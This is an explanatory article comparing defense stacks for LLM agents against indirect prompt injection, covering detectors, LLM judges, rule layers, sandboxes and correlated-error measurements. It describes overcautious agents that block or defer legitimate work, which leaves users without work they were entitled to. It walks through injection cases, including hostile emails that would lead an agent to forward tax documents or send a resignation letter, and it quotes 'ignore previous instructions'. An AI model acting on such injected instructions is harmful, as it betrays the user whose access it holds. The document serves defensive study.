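# Stacking every defense or choosing a subset in LLM agent security

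## LLM agents, their defenses and how blocking is measured

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts through tools. It can open email, edit files, browse web pages or run code, and it uses the results to decide what to do next. Strangers write much of the content it reads and can include instructions for the agent to follow. Developers guard against this with several defense layers at once. A defense layer is any mechanism that can stop, change or escalate what an agent reads or does, and the layers that run together on one agent form a stack. Every layer also stops some legitimate work, and two layers may stop the same attacks, so it isn't clear that running all of them is better than running a well-chosen few.

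### From an email to a harmful tool call

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's loop as a recursion. The user sends a query q, and the agent A responds with a first tool call, t₀ = A(q). The environment runs the call and returns a result o₀, which becomes the agent's next input, so t₁ = A(o₀). This repeats until the agent makes no more calls or reaches a limit on rounds. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the same loop into eight stages, but simple agents skip planning and reflection and do little more than read, decide and call tools.

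Tool results are the agent's weak point. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes the developer's system prompt and the user's request as trusted input and tool results as untrusted. All three go into a single context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. Separators mark the boundaries between them, but the model processes the context as one sequence and nothing enforces those boundaries. The model can therefore treat text in a tool result as an instruction.

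OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, describes a hypothetical case. A user asks the agent to summarize the main points of their unread email. The agent opens the inbox, and one of the messages tells it to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. Reading the message does no harm in itself, but the agent must then choose its next call. If it treats the attacker's instruction as part of its task, it finds the documents and sends them, using the access the user gave it to summarize email.

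In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in content that the agent reads. In testing, OpenAI's automated attacker found a working example, an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability through which one email made Microsoft Copilot leak files.

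OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses such attacks with two terms from older software security. The attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that does damage in the wrong context). In the tax example, the inbox is the source and the send function is the sink.

### Defenses along the loop

Developers can also train the model to resist attacks before the loop starts. They show it poisoned inputs, each with a good and a bad response, and train it to prefer the good one, so that it keeps summarizing when it reads the forwarding request. *SecPO* (2026) found that training on simulated attacks also protected a model against stronger attacks it had not been trained on. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure, but still recommends putting detectors and sandboxes around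 it.

The developer can also change the text that the model receives. One method puts delimiters around every tool result and tells the model to ignore commands inside them. Another, "sandwiching", repeats the user's request after each tool result. When Wang and colleagues ran four such defenses on GPT-4o-mini, running time stayed within about 6% of the undefended agent's, but security barely improved.

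An input detector is a classifier that scans tool results before the model reads them. When it flags a passage, some systems abort the run, others remove the passage, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a warning beside it in the context. OpenAI doubts that filtering inputs can be enough. It has found that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, and that detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

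Once the model has chosen a tool call, an LLM judge (a language model asked whether an input or action is safe) can approve or block the call before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers strip out tool results, so the judge never sees the hostile email, and the agent's own prose, so its arguments can't sway the judge. Even without the email, the judge can compare the call with the user's request, and forwarding tax documents doesn't match a request for a summary. The extra model calls add running time. Task Shield, a defense that uses a second model to check whether actions fit the user's task, roughly tripled running time in tests by Wang and colleagues.

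A rule layer acts at the same point but applies fixed rules without consulting a model. Claude Code, for example, has a fixed list of read-only tools that need no further check. A shop can cap the refunds its support agent may grant, whatever the customer says. Permission policies such as "may read mail, may not send it" also belong to this layer. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a hybrid called a tool filter. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the model picks the tools the task needs, and the rest become unavailable. A summary needs no send function, so the tax attack has no sink. The filter cut attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It can't help when the task's own tools are enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases.

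A sandbox acts at the execution step, running the tool call in an enclosure that limits which files and networks it can reach. Anthropic calls this safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. This limits its use for an email assistant, which needs network access to send mail.

The remaining layer is human approval, in which the agent stops to ask the user for permission. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For the same post, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code,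 and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product, so 13.6% may be too low for a careful engineer on a live system. Even so, the result suggests that human approval is not a strong layer.

### Veto, cascade and vote

If any layer can block an action on its own, an attack succeeds only when every layer misses it, which is called a joint miss. Adding a layer can reduce the number of successful attacks and cannot increase it, provided that the layers don't interfere with one another. But a legitimate action must also pass every layer, and a new layer can block one by mistake without any other layer being able to overrule it. Adding layers therefore reduces missed attacks and increases false alarms, by amounts that depend on how often the layers err on the same cases.

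In the tester study, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the humans blocked only six that it had allowed. If either could veto a command, the two together would have stopped 943. The marginal gain from the human layer, meaning the additional attacks stopped by adding it, is therefore six. If the humans were already in place, adding the automated check would stop 800 more. A layer's marginal gain thus depends on which layers are already running.

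A cascade sends only doubtful cases on to the next stage. Claude Code's judge is a cascade with two stages. The first is fast and gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err toward blocking, and the second is slower and reasons through whatever the first flagged. Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, while the full cascade wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user asked for, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The cascade reverses the logic of a veto because it blocks an action only when both stages flag it.

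In a vote, several layers check the same item, and the system blocks it if enough of them flag it. With three detectors and a threshold of two, a single false alarm can't block a legitimate email, but an attack that only one detector flags gets through. A threshold of one is the same as a veto, because any one detector can block the item.

Products mix these arrangements. In Claude Code, an injected instruction has to get past the input detector and then produce a tool call that the judge accepts. Many routine actions skip the judge, however, and three denials in a row bring in a human. A configuration is a particular choice of layers, along with their order, thresholds and responses. Two developers who both run "everything" may have quite different configurations.

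### What the measures count

Many of the terms used to compare configurations come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built and many later studies use. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, so 16 banking tasks and nine goals give 144 cases. Ordinary code checks the outcome, including any changes to the environment, because the injection could also manipulate a language model used as the grader.

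AgentDojo has three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Overblocking means stopping or refusing legitimate content, actions or tasks. AgentDojo has no separate measure for it, so a study has to count it separately. The invented figures below show all four measures for 100 ordinary tasks and 200 attack cases.

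| Measure | No defense | Detector that aborts the run |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 50 of 200 = 25% | 10 of 200 = 5% |
| Benign utility | 80 of 100 = 80% | 68 of 100 = 68% |
| Utility under attack | 110 of 200 = 55% | 90 of 200 = 45% |
| Overblocking (ordinary tasks stopped) | 0 of 100 = 0% | 15 of 100 = 15% |

The detector stopped 15 ordinary tasks, but benign utility fell by only 12 points because the agent would have failed three of those tasks anyway. Utility under attack also fell, even though far fewer attacks succeeded, since aborting a run protects the user but leaves the task unfinished.

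Attack success alone is not enough to judge a defense, because an agent that does nothing scores zero. For this reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring task performance alongside attack outcomes. Wang and colleagues found that Progent, a policy-based defense, had the lowest attack success of those they tested on one type of attack, but utility dropped below 30%. It ran faster than the undefended agent because it refused so early. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the agent often put off financial actions that it found underspecified. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act.

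Wrong blocks can be counted per action or per job, and Claude Code's 0.4% is per action. If wrong blocks were independent, a job with 100 checked actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one. Whether that ruins the job depends on what happens next, and in Claude Code the agent usually finds another way. Attack success rates also depend on what is counted. AgentDojo's strict check does not count a transfer to the wrong account as a success, even when the agent tried to do what the attacker wanted. *Render Before Reading* adds a relaxed count that includes such attempts.

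Scores from different papers may not refer to the same cases. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 task pairs for AgentDojo version 1.2.1, up from the original 629, and the increase is all in the office workspace. The tasks also have a gap that may be more relevant to overblocking. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentDojo's user prompts mostly settle in advance what the agent should do, whereas real users say things like "follow the steps in this file". By their count, 34 of 41 published defenses can't support such requests, so a defense can score well on benign utility in AgentDojo and still block a good deal of work elsewhere.

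### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set uses the same attacks against every defense, while an adaptive attacker knows the defense and adjusts to it. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defense that stops one specific attack and little else, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. Many researchers don't add any. For example, *SecOPD* and *Heads of Security* (2026) both ran it with one of its stock attacks.

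*AutoDojo* (2026) compared a stock attack with attacks generated for the defended agent, using DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a frontier model. With no defense, the stock attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. PIGuard, an input detector, cut that to 0.0% but also lowered benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. The generated attacks then succeeded against the defended agent 8.2% of the time, more often than the stock attack had with no defense. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites a starker result, in which a simple sanitizer brought attack success to zero on four public benchmarks, and the researchers concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening.

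A fair comparison of stacks has to hold all of this constant. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which covers defenses for an agent's stored memory, does so when measuring the defenses' side effects. It keeps the model, questions and grading the same while testing each of four defenses alone and then all four together. A full comparison also has to determine, for the same agent and threats, whether running every available layer stops more attacks than running only some of them, and whether stopping those extra attacks is worth the legitimate work that the extra layers block.

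## Three views on how many defenses to run

Developers have to release agents before anyone has fully compared defense stacks, and their advisers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some recommend running every available layer. Some would keep only the layers that measurably improve the stack as a whole. Others would start with hard limits on what the agent can do and put detectors and judges second.

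All three views draw on older principles of computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for secure systems, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies three of them to agents. Least privilege means giving a component only the rights its task needs. Complete mediation means checking every access, not just the first. Psychological acceptability means keeping security from getting in the user's way. Defense in depth emerged in the following decades, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most prominent addition to the original eight. It means placing several varied and redundant defenses around a resource, so that when an attacker gets past one, the others can still stop or detect the intrusion. The definition doesn't set the number of defenses or require each one to add something the others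 lack.

### Run every layer

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues for defending every part of an agent system. Chu reviewed 116 papers and divided the system into seven parts: the foundation model, its reasoning, its memory, the tools it runs, its coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of outside suppliers, and governance, which covers logs and accountability. The survey's central theorem holds that a control in one part cannot detect an attack confined to another. In the worst case, a developer who hardens the model but leaves its tools undefended is no safer against attacks on the tools than a developer who protects neither.

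An attacker can hide an instruction in a document that the agent stores in its long-term memory, and the instruction may take effect weeks later in an unrelated session. A filter that checks only the later session's incoming text will miss the instruction because it comes from memory. However good the filter is, the developer also needs to restrict what the agent can write to memory.

Chu therefore recommends a minimum stack for agents in production, made of five pairs of controls:

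- a safety-trained model, and a filter on tool results
- access control on memory, and a record of where each entry came from
- sandboxed tools, and authentication of the servers that supply them
- signed messages between agents, and monitoring for correlated behavior
- logs of every action, and compulsory human review of irreversible ones

That makes ten controls for a "minimal" stack, although a single agent with no long-term memory would have little use for the second and fourth pairs. Chu also recommends a combination of defenses for each of seven kinds of attack. The one for indirect prompt injection combines a method for separating instructions from data, a filter on tool output, a sandbox, and user confirmation of irreversible actions. Chu requires all four together and assumes the attacker knows about them. Even with all four, some attacks remain, such as instructions that survive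 into memory. When Chu plotted published defenses on a grid of seven parts and four time scales, seven of the 28 cells had no defense, and researchers had already documented attacks in three of those seven. On this view, most agents have too few layers of defense.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the layered defenses in the Gemini assistant. Google trained the model on adversarial data and then added five defenses. Classifiers scan emails and files and discard those that contain malicious instructions. Text added around the content instructs the model to stick to the user's task. A sanitizer blocks external images and removes suspicious links from the answer, which closes the route that EchoLeak used. Gemini asks the user to confirm risky operations, such as deleting calendar events. Finally, Gemini notifies users when a defense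 has stopped something, so they can recognize similar attacks later.

An attacker whose email gets past the classifier still has to overcome the reminder, and then do damage without a suspicious link, an external image or an action that needs confirmation. Google doesn't promise to stop every attack. Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive, so that attackers fall back on methods that are easier to spot or take more resources. This argument holds even if every layer lets some attacks through, provided that each one takes effort or money to get past.

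Another argument for stacking is that several mediocre layers can together give very good protection. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their errors are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, identifies this multiplication as the usual justification for stacking checks on an agent's actions.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives the same advice, based on the weaknesses of each defense. *Input threats*, a page of its AI Exchange, lists seven layers of protection against prompt injection. It describes none as sufficient alone and calls the combination of all seven "the typical best practice".

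| Layer | What the developer does | Flaw, according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Model alignment | Trains and instructs the model to resist manipulation | Models remain easy to mislead |
| Input and output handling | Filters, sanitizes and detects injected instructions | New workarounds keep appearing; false positives and negatives are a substantial risk |
| Human oversight | Asks a person to approve selected critical actions | People tire of approving, and may lack the expertise or context |
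| Automated oversight | Stops a summarizer that tries to send a thousand emails | It reacts only once the behavior has begun |
| User-based least privilege | Lets the agent reach only that user's email | Users often hold far more rights than the agent needs |
| Intent-based least privilege | Lets the summarizer read email and nothing else | Nobody always knows the agent's task in advance |
| Just-in-time authorization | Gives the agent that writes the summary no access to the mail server | OWASP lists none |

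The defenses in the table have different flaws, which is the reason to combine them. Fatigue doesn't affect an automated check, for example, and a wrong guess about the agent's task doesn't affect a filter. Attackers also change their methods, so a developer who removes a layer because it added nothing in recent tests risks losing protection against later attacks.

### Run a measured subset

Yang argues that a layer can stop attacks on its own without improving the stack. After running one rule layer and four LLM judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, Yang recommends that developers first choose layers that work by different mechanisms and then measure the assembled stack. According to Yang, an earlier study of a seven-layer defense against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) recommends the same two steps. Developers following the first step would pair a rule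 layer with a judge rather than use two judges, because the judges in Yang's data tended to miss the same actions. Yang says this step only narrows the options. Developers still need to measure the finished stack, because knowing that two layers err on different cases does not tell them how many attacks will get through.

Yang argues for reporting a layer's marginal gain to the stack rather than its score when tested alone. If a developer extends a rule layer with patterns for attacks that the judges already catch, the layer's own score improves but the stack performs no better. Yang saw this happen with a package of rules for cloud services. Conversely, a layer with a poor score may still catch a few attacks that every other layer misses.

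*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compares a model with no defenses, two versions that each add exactly one family of defenses, and a version with a full stack. The single-family versions let a developer trace a closed threat to the family that closed it. Testing only the full stack would show that the threat was closed, but not which defenses were responsible.

Incident reports are a poor substitute for such tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks in LLM applications puts prompt injection first, though it would not have made the list on raw incident counts. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but a developer with five layers of defense and no incidents still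 can't tell which layers stopped attacks.

The other half of the case is that each added veto brings more false alarms. In the invented example below, a stack faces 1,000 attacks and 1,000 legitimate actions. Each layer misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate actions, and all errors are independent.

| Layer added | Extra attacks stopped | Extra legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
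| First | 900 | 50 |
| Second | 90 | about 48 |
| Third | 9 | about 45 |

The third layer stops a hundredth as many attacks as the first and blocks nearly as much legitimate work. If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, it stops even fewer. If their false alarms overlap, it also blocks less additional legitimate work, so the net effect depends on which kind of error overlaps more, which a developer can only learn by measuring. The table also overstates the third layer's value because it assumes equal numbers of attacks and legitimate actions, while most agents handle far more legitimate requests than attacks.

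Defenses that block legitimate work can weaken security. Zhang and colleagues point out that people tend to avoid or disable overly burdensome protections, and they cite Robert Morris's three rules for a secure computer: do not own one, do not power it on, and do not use it. Even Chu, who wants ten controls, complains that most published evaluations leave out how often a defense flags legitimate behavior. Chu gives the example of a defense that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behavior, which would make it unusable in practice.

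Anyone who chooses defenses by measuring them has to decide what counts as stopping an attack. Some judges can return "review", which sends the action to a person. Whether that counts as a stop depends on whether someone is there to receive it, and in Yang's study, changing how "review" was counted reversed five conclusions. Yang therefore asks evaluators to state which verdicts count as a stop, and to report results both ways when one layer often defers to a person. Evaluators should also record which model version handled each call, because a provider can serve a different version from the one requested.

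### Limit what the agent can do first

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and a badly built site runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, since nothing inside them separates instructions from data. Detectors, training and delimiters all try to impose that separation. They can lower the odds of a successful attack, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

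David C prefers an older comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. They should therefore focus more on deterministic safeguards that constrain the system's actions than on keeping hostile text away from the model. In the tax example, an agent without a send function can't send the documents even if it fully obeys the hostile email.

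OWASP takes a similar position in its 2026 list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP considers it most effective to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

Several proposals turn this into a rule designers can apply. David C relays one from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. A stranger may not open the user's tax folder, so the agent may not open it while reading the stranger's email. OWASP lists an "Agentic Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things in a single session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that summarizes email needs only the first two.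 An agent that also sends replies does all three, so the rule requires a human to supervise it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds such limits into the way the agent runs. It converts the user's request into restricted code that runs in a sandbox, whereas an ordinary agent chooses each tool call as it reads. Each value in the program carries metadata, called capabilities, about what the program may do with it. Policies govern where data may flow, and the system checks the capabilities before every tool call. For the email summary, the code would fetch the unread messages, summarize them and show the result to the user. The hostile message is only a value to summarize, so its request to forward tax documents cannot add a step to the program. If a later step tries to send the documents somewhere, the policy can block it because of what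 the data is and where it is going, even if no one has recognized the email as an attack.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different design, AgentSandbox. A persistent agent holds the user's long-term profile and never interacts with the outside world. For each task, it creates an ephemeral agent that communicates with external services and exists only until the task is done. A data minimizer selects which facts about the user the ephemeral agent receives, a response filter checks what comes back, and an input/output firewall inspects all traffic with outside services.

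In the paper's example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool adds a note to its results telling the agent to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker. AgentSandbox's firewall first converts outside content into a fixed structure for the task. A structure with fields for airline, time and price would have no place for the note. If the note got through anyway, it would reach a temporary agent that holds only the data for this trip.

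Only the firewall in AgentSandbox follows fixed rules. The data minimizer and the response filter follow policies that the system writes as prompts and revises according to how well earlier tasks went. Zhang and colleagues chose this mixture because agents' plans change as they learn new facts, and static, hand-written access policies soon become inadequate. The minimizer and filter adapt to these changes, and the firewall is meant to keep their mistakes from violating basic safety and privacy requirements. Zhang and colleagues thus partly agree with critics of fixed limits, since whoever writes the limits can't foresee every legitimate task.

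Not every fixed rule limits what an agent can do. CaMeL and a missing send function are strong because they take away a capability, but a rule that tries to recognize bad text or bad commands is still a detector, even if it is deterministic. David C warns against relying on deny-lists, such as one that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase the same request in endless ways. Yang acknowledges that an attacker who knows the rules for detecting bad commands can write an action that matches none of them.

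### Where the views meet and where they part

None of these writers would rely on a single layer. Zhang and colleagues want several because no current measure offers a formal guarantee. David C follows the design limits with techniques that make injection harder, such as marking external content as data, and then with monitoring, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed tool calls can reveal the attempt. Yang's rule layer missed about half of the dangerous actions in a field its rules didn't cover, and Yang rejects the idea that such a layer is enough. Google's stack includes link removal and user confirmation, which don't depend on the model resisting an attack. OWASP belongs to two camps because it recommends all seven layers but describes five of them as ways to limit the damage after an injection succeeds. It also advises against relying on probabilistic filters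 alone.

The three views differ in the evidence they require. Developers who run everything by default keep a defense until someone shows that it does harm, while those who select by measurement leave it out until someone shows that it helps. Those who start with limits on what the agent can do would install them before any such test, because the case for them doesn't depend on how often the model is fooled.

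Chu's theorem is compatible with more than one of these positions. It supports putting some control in every part of the system that an attacker can reach, but gives no reason to run three detectors on the same inbox. A developer could accept the theorem and still choose only a few layers within each part.

The remaining disagreements come down to seven questions, most of which developers can test:

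1. Do different defenses miss the same attacks? The multiplication argument needs their errors to be independent, or close to it. If one cunning email fools every model that reads it, a second and third judge add little.

2. Does a full stack block more than its best parts? Full coverage predicts that it does, at least when the attacks are varied. Yang's advice allows for a pair of well-matched layers to do nearly as well as five.

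3. What can a further layer add once the known attacks are blocked? When a test shows no successful attacks, the next layer's measured gain has to be zero. One developer will take that as a reason to leave the layer out, another as a sign that the test was too easy.

4. Can an added defense weaken the others? Google and Zhang and colleagues describe layers that support one another. But layers also change what the agent and the later checks get to read, and the simple arithmetic of vetoes ignores this.

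5. How much legitimate work do added layers cost? Everybody accepts that there is a cost. They disagree about its size, and Chu's complaint about missing false-positive rates suggests that much of the literature can't settle the matter. Hard limits have a cost of their own, since an agent that can't send mail can't send the mail its user wanted.

6. Is a layer worth keeping for attacks that nobody has seen yet? A layer with no measured gain might still be good insurance. Yang's measurements involved no attacker who adapted to the defenses, so they can't rule that out. Limits on capability should hold against new wording as well as old, but only for the actions they cover.

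7. How should a developer weigh blocked attacks against blocked work? A leaked tax return and a delayed email summary have no common unit, and the answer will differ between an agent that reads public web pages and one that moves money. David C would also keep open the option of not using a language model at all, where a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains.

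## Whether different defenses miss the same attacks

The multiplication argument requires two layers' errors to be independent, but the layers' separate scores don't show whether they are. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks may miss entirely different ones, so that nothing gets past both, or exactly the same ones, so that the second detector is redundant. To find out, a developer has to run both detectors on the same attacks and count the ones that both miss.

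### The joint-miss formula

An agent might have two layers that check each attack, either of which can block it. Layer 1 misses a share p₁ of attacks and layer 2 misses a share p₂. If their errors are independent, layer 2 also misses a share p₂ of the attacks that get past layer 1, so both layers miss a share p₁ × p₂ of all attacks.

When the errors are related, the product needs a correction. Record each layer's result as 1 for a miss and 0 for a block. Multiplying the two results gives 1 only when both layers miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. For a result that is always 0 or 1 and averages p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). This gives

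joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that multiplying the miss rates is the special case in which ρ is zero. The table applies the formula to 1,000 attacks and two layers that each miss 10%, so layer 1 lets 100 attacks through.

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that both layers miss | Extra attacks that layer 2 stops |
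|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

A positive correlation shrinks the gain from layer 2 but doesn't by itself make the layer useless. The gain is p₁ times the share of layer 1's misses that layer 2 blocks, so it is above zero whenever layer 2 blocks any attack that layer 1 misses. At a correlation of 0.4, more than four times as many attacks get past both layers as multiplying their miss rates would give, but layer 2 still stops over half of the attacks that reach it.

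The correlation can also be negative. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of about −0.11 means that each layer catches everything the other misses. The correlation can reach 1 only if both layers miss the same share of attacks, because a layer that misses more than the other must miss some attacks that the other catches.

The formula assumes that both layers check the same input, which is false if one layer rewrites the text before the next one reads it.

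### Rules and judges on the same 560 actions

Yang measured these correlations for layers that check an agent's actions before they run. The rule layer searched each proposed action for 174 text patterns. The four LLM judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every layer returned a verdict of allow, warn, block or review, where review sends the action to a person. Yang assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, so the test measured only whether the layers stopped the resulting action.

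Of the 1,119 actions, 560 were labeled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". A miss is an error on a "block" action. Yang hid each action's human-written description from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of "block" actions contained a word that revealed the danger. A review verdict is a catch in the study's primary count of misses and a miss in its strict count.

On the primary count, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions (10.5%). If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action about six times (1.1%), but they did so 29 times (5.2%). The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43. The rule layer missed 75 actions, more than either judge, but it and Opus missed only seven of the same actions, close to the eight expected from independent errors.

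Opus alone misses 59 attacks. Adding Haiku would catch 30 of them, and adding the rule layer would catch 52, even though the rule layer alone is less accurate than Haiku. The same pattern holds for the other pairs of a rule layer and an Anthropic judge.

| Pair (primary count) | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 6 | 29 | 1.32 |
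| Haiku + Sonnet | 10 | 43 | 1.28 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 10 | 49 | 1.21 |
| Rules + Haiku | 8 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Rules + Opus | 8 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 13 | 10 | 2.13 |

The last column uses a measure that Yang defines to make stacks comparable when their layers differ in accuracy. It gives the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each of them missed attacks at the stack's typical rate. The typical rate g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each miss a share g, all of them miss gⁿ, so

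n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Haiku and Opus each have a miss rate of 59/560, so g is 0.1054 and its logarithm is −2.250. Their joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.0518, with a logarithm of −2.961. The ratio of the second logarithm to the first is 1.32, so the two judges together stop as many attacks as 1.32 independent layers of the same quality would.

Two fully independent layers score 2, but two completely redundant ones can score above 1. If the worse layer misses every attack the better one misses, the joint miss rate equals the better layer's own rate. When the two rates differ, this is lower than their geometric mean, so the score is above 1 even though the worse layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports this minimum, or floor, next to each score.

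Under the strict count, pairs of judges scored 1.22 to 1.44, with floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rule layer plus one judge scored 1.86 to 2.09, with floors of 1.01 to 1.09. All four judges together scored 1.65, less than the rule layer with any single judge.

### How firm the split is

The scores for individual judges were unstable. During collection, the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus with an older version of the model, mostly without visible sign. Yang later reran the three Anthropic judges with the version fixed on every call. An older Sonnet then missed 21 actions on the primary count, where the newer one had missed 95. But the gap between the two kinds of pair remained. Under the strict count, judge pairs scored 1.20 to 1.37 and rule-plus-judge pairs scored 1.88 to 2.18. The relationship between the layers' errors seems to be more stable than the number of errors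 each layer makes.

This doesn't prove that the rules and the judges err independently. Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang set the range of association that would count as independence, and none of the four rule-plus-judge pairs met that standard. Most of the estimates were too imprecise to tell. Yang discarded a looser test that all four pairs passed, because two judges whose errors were plainly related also passed it. The study therefore shows only that it detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, and that the estimates are close to zero. The gap between the two groups is also clear only when all three collections of actions are pooled. Within each collection, rule-plus-judge pairs scored higher, but the margins of error overlapped.

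The choice of actions may also have helped the rule layer. Its developers had tuned the rules on one collection of 300 actions. A second collection, of 630, came from the same project, and the developers had added rules when its cases exposed gaps. Only the remaining 189 actions came from a field that the rules did not target.

For an outside check, Yang used RedCode-Exec, a set of risky shell commands from another research team. On the strict count, the rule layer missed 431 of the 558 commands that all three Anthropic judges processed, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The rule-plus-judge pairs scored a little under halfway between their floor and full independence, and the judge pairs only 11% to 19% of the way. Mixing mechanisms again scored higher, but its advantage was much smaller on these commands, which were hard for nearly every layer to catch.

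### Judges from different vendors

Yang's data offer limited support for choosing a second judge from another company to get different errors. On the primary count, pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored 1.40 to 1.57, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for all-Anthropic pairs. Under the strict count, the gap halved. Some of the remaining gap may reflect differences in data collection, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model version or the prompt around the cases.

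A cleaner test used a judge from DeepSeek, with the model version recorded on every call. Its pairings with the other four judges scored 1.26 to 1.34 under the strict count, similar to two judges from the same vendor. The lowest score, 1.26, was with GPT-5.5, even though the two models come from different companies and their verdicts were collected separately. DeepSeek paired with the rule layer scored 1.83.

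Research on models that judge answers has also found shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across all six frontier models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40).

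Such studies often convert the correlation ρ among n judges into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n−1)ρ). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 give 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied a similar idea to nine judges from seven model families and found about 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes, with almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. These figures describe how much independent evidence a set of votes contains, whereas Yang's measure describes how many attacks get past every layer, so the two cannot be compared directly. The judges in both voting studies also compared or labelled text rather than deciding whether an agent could act.

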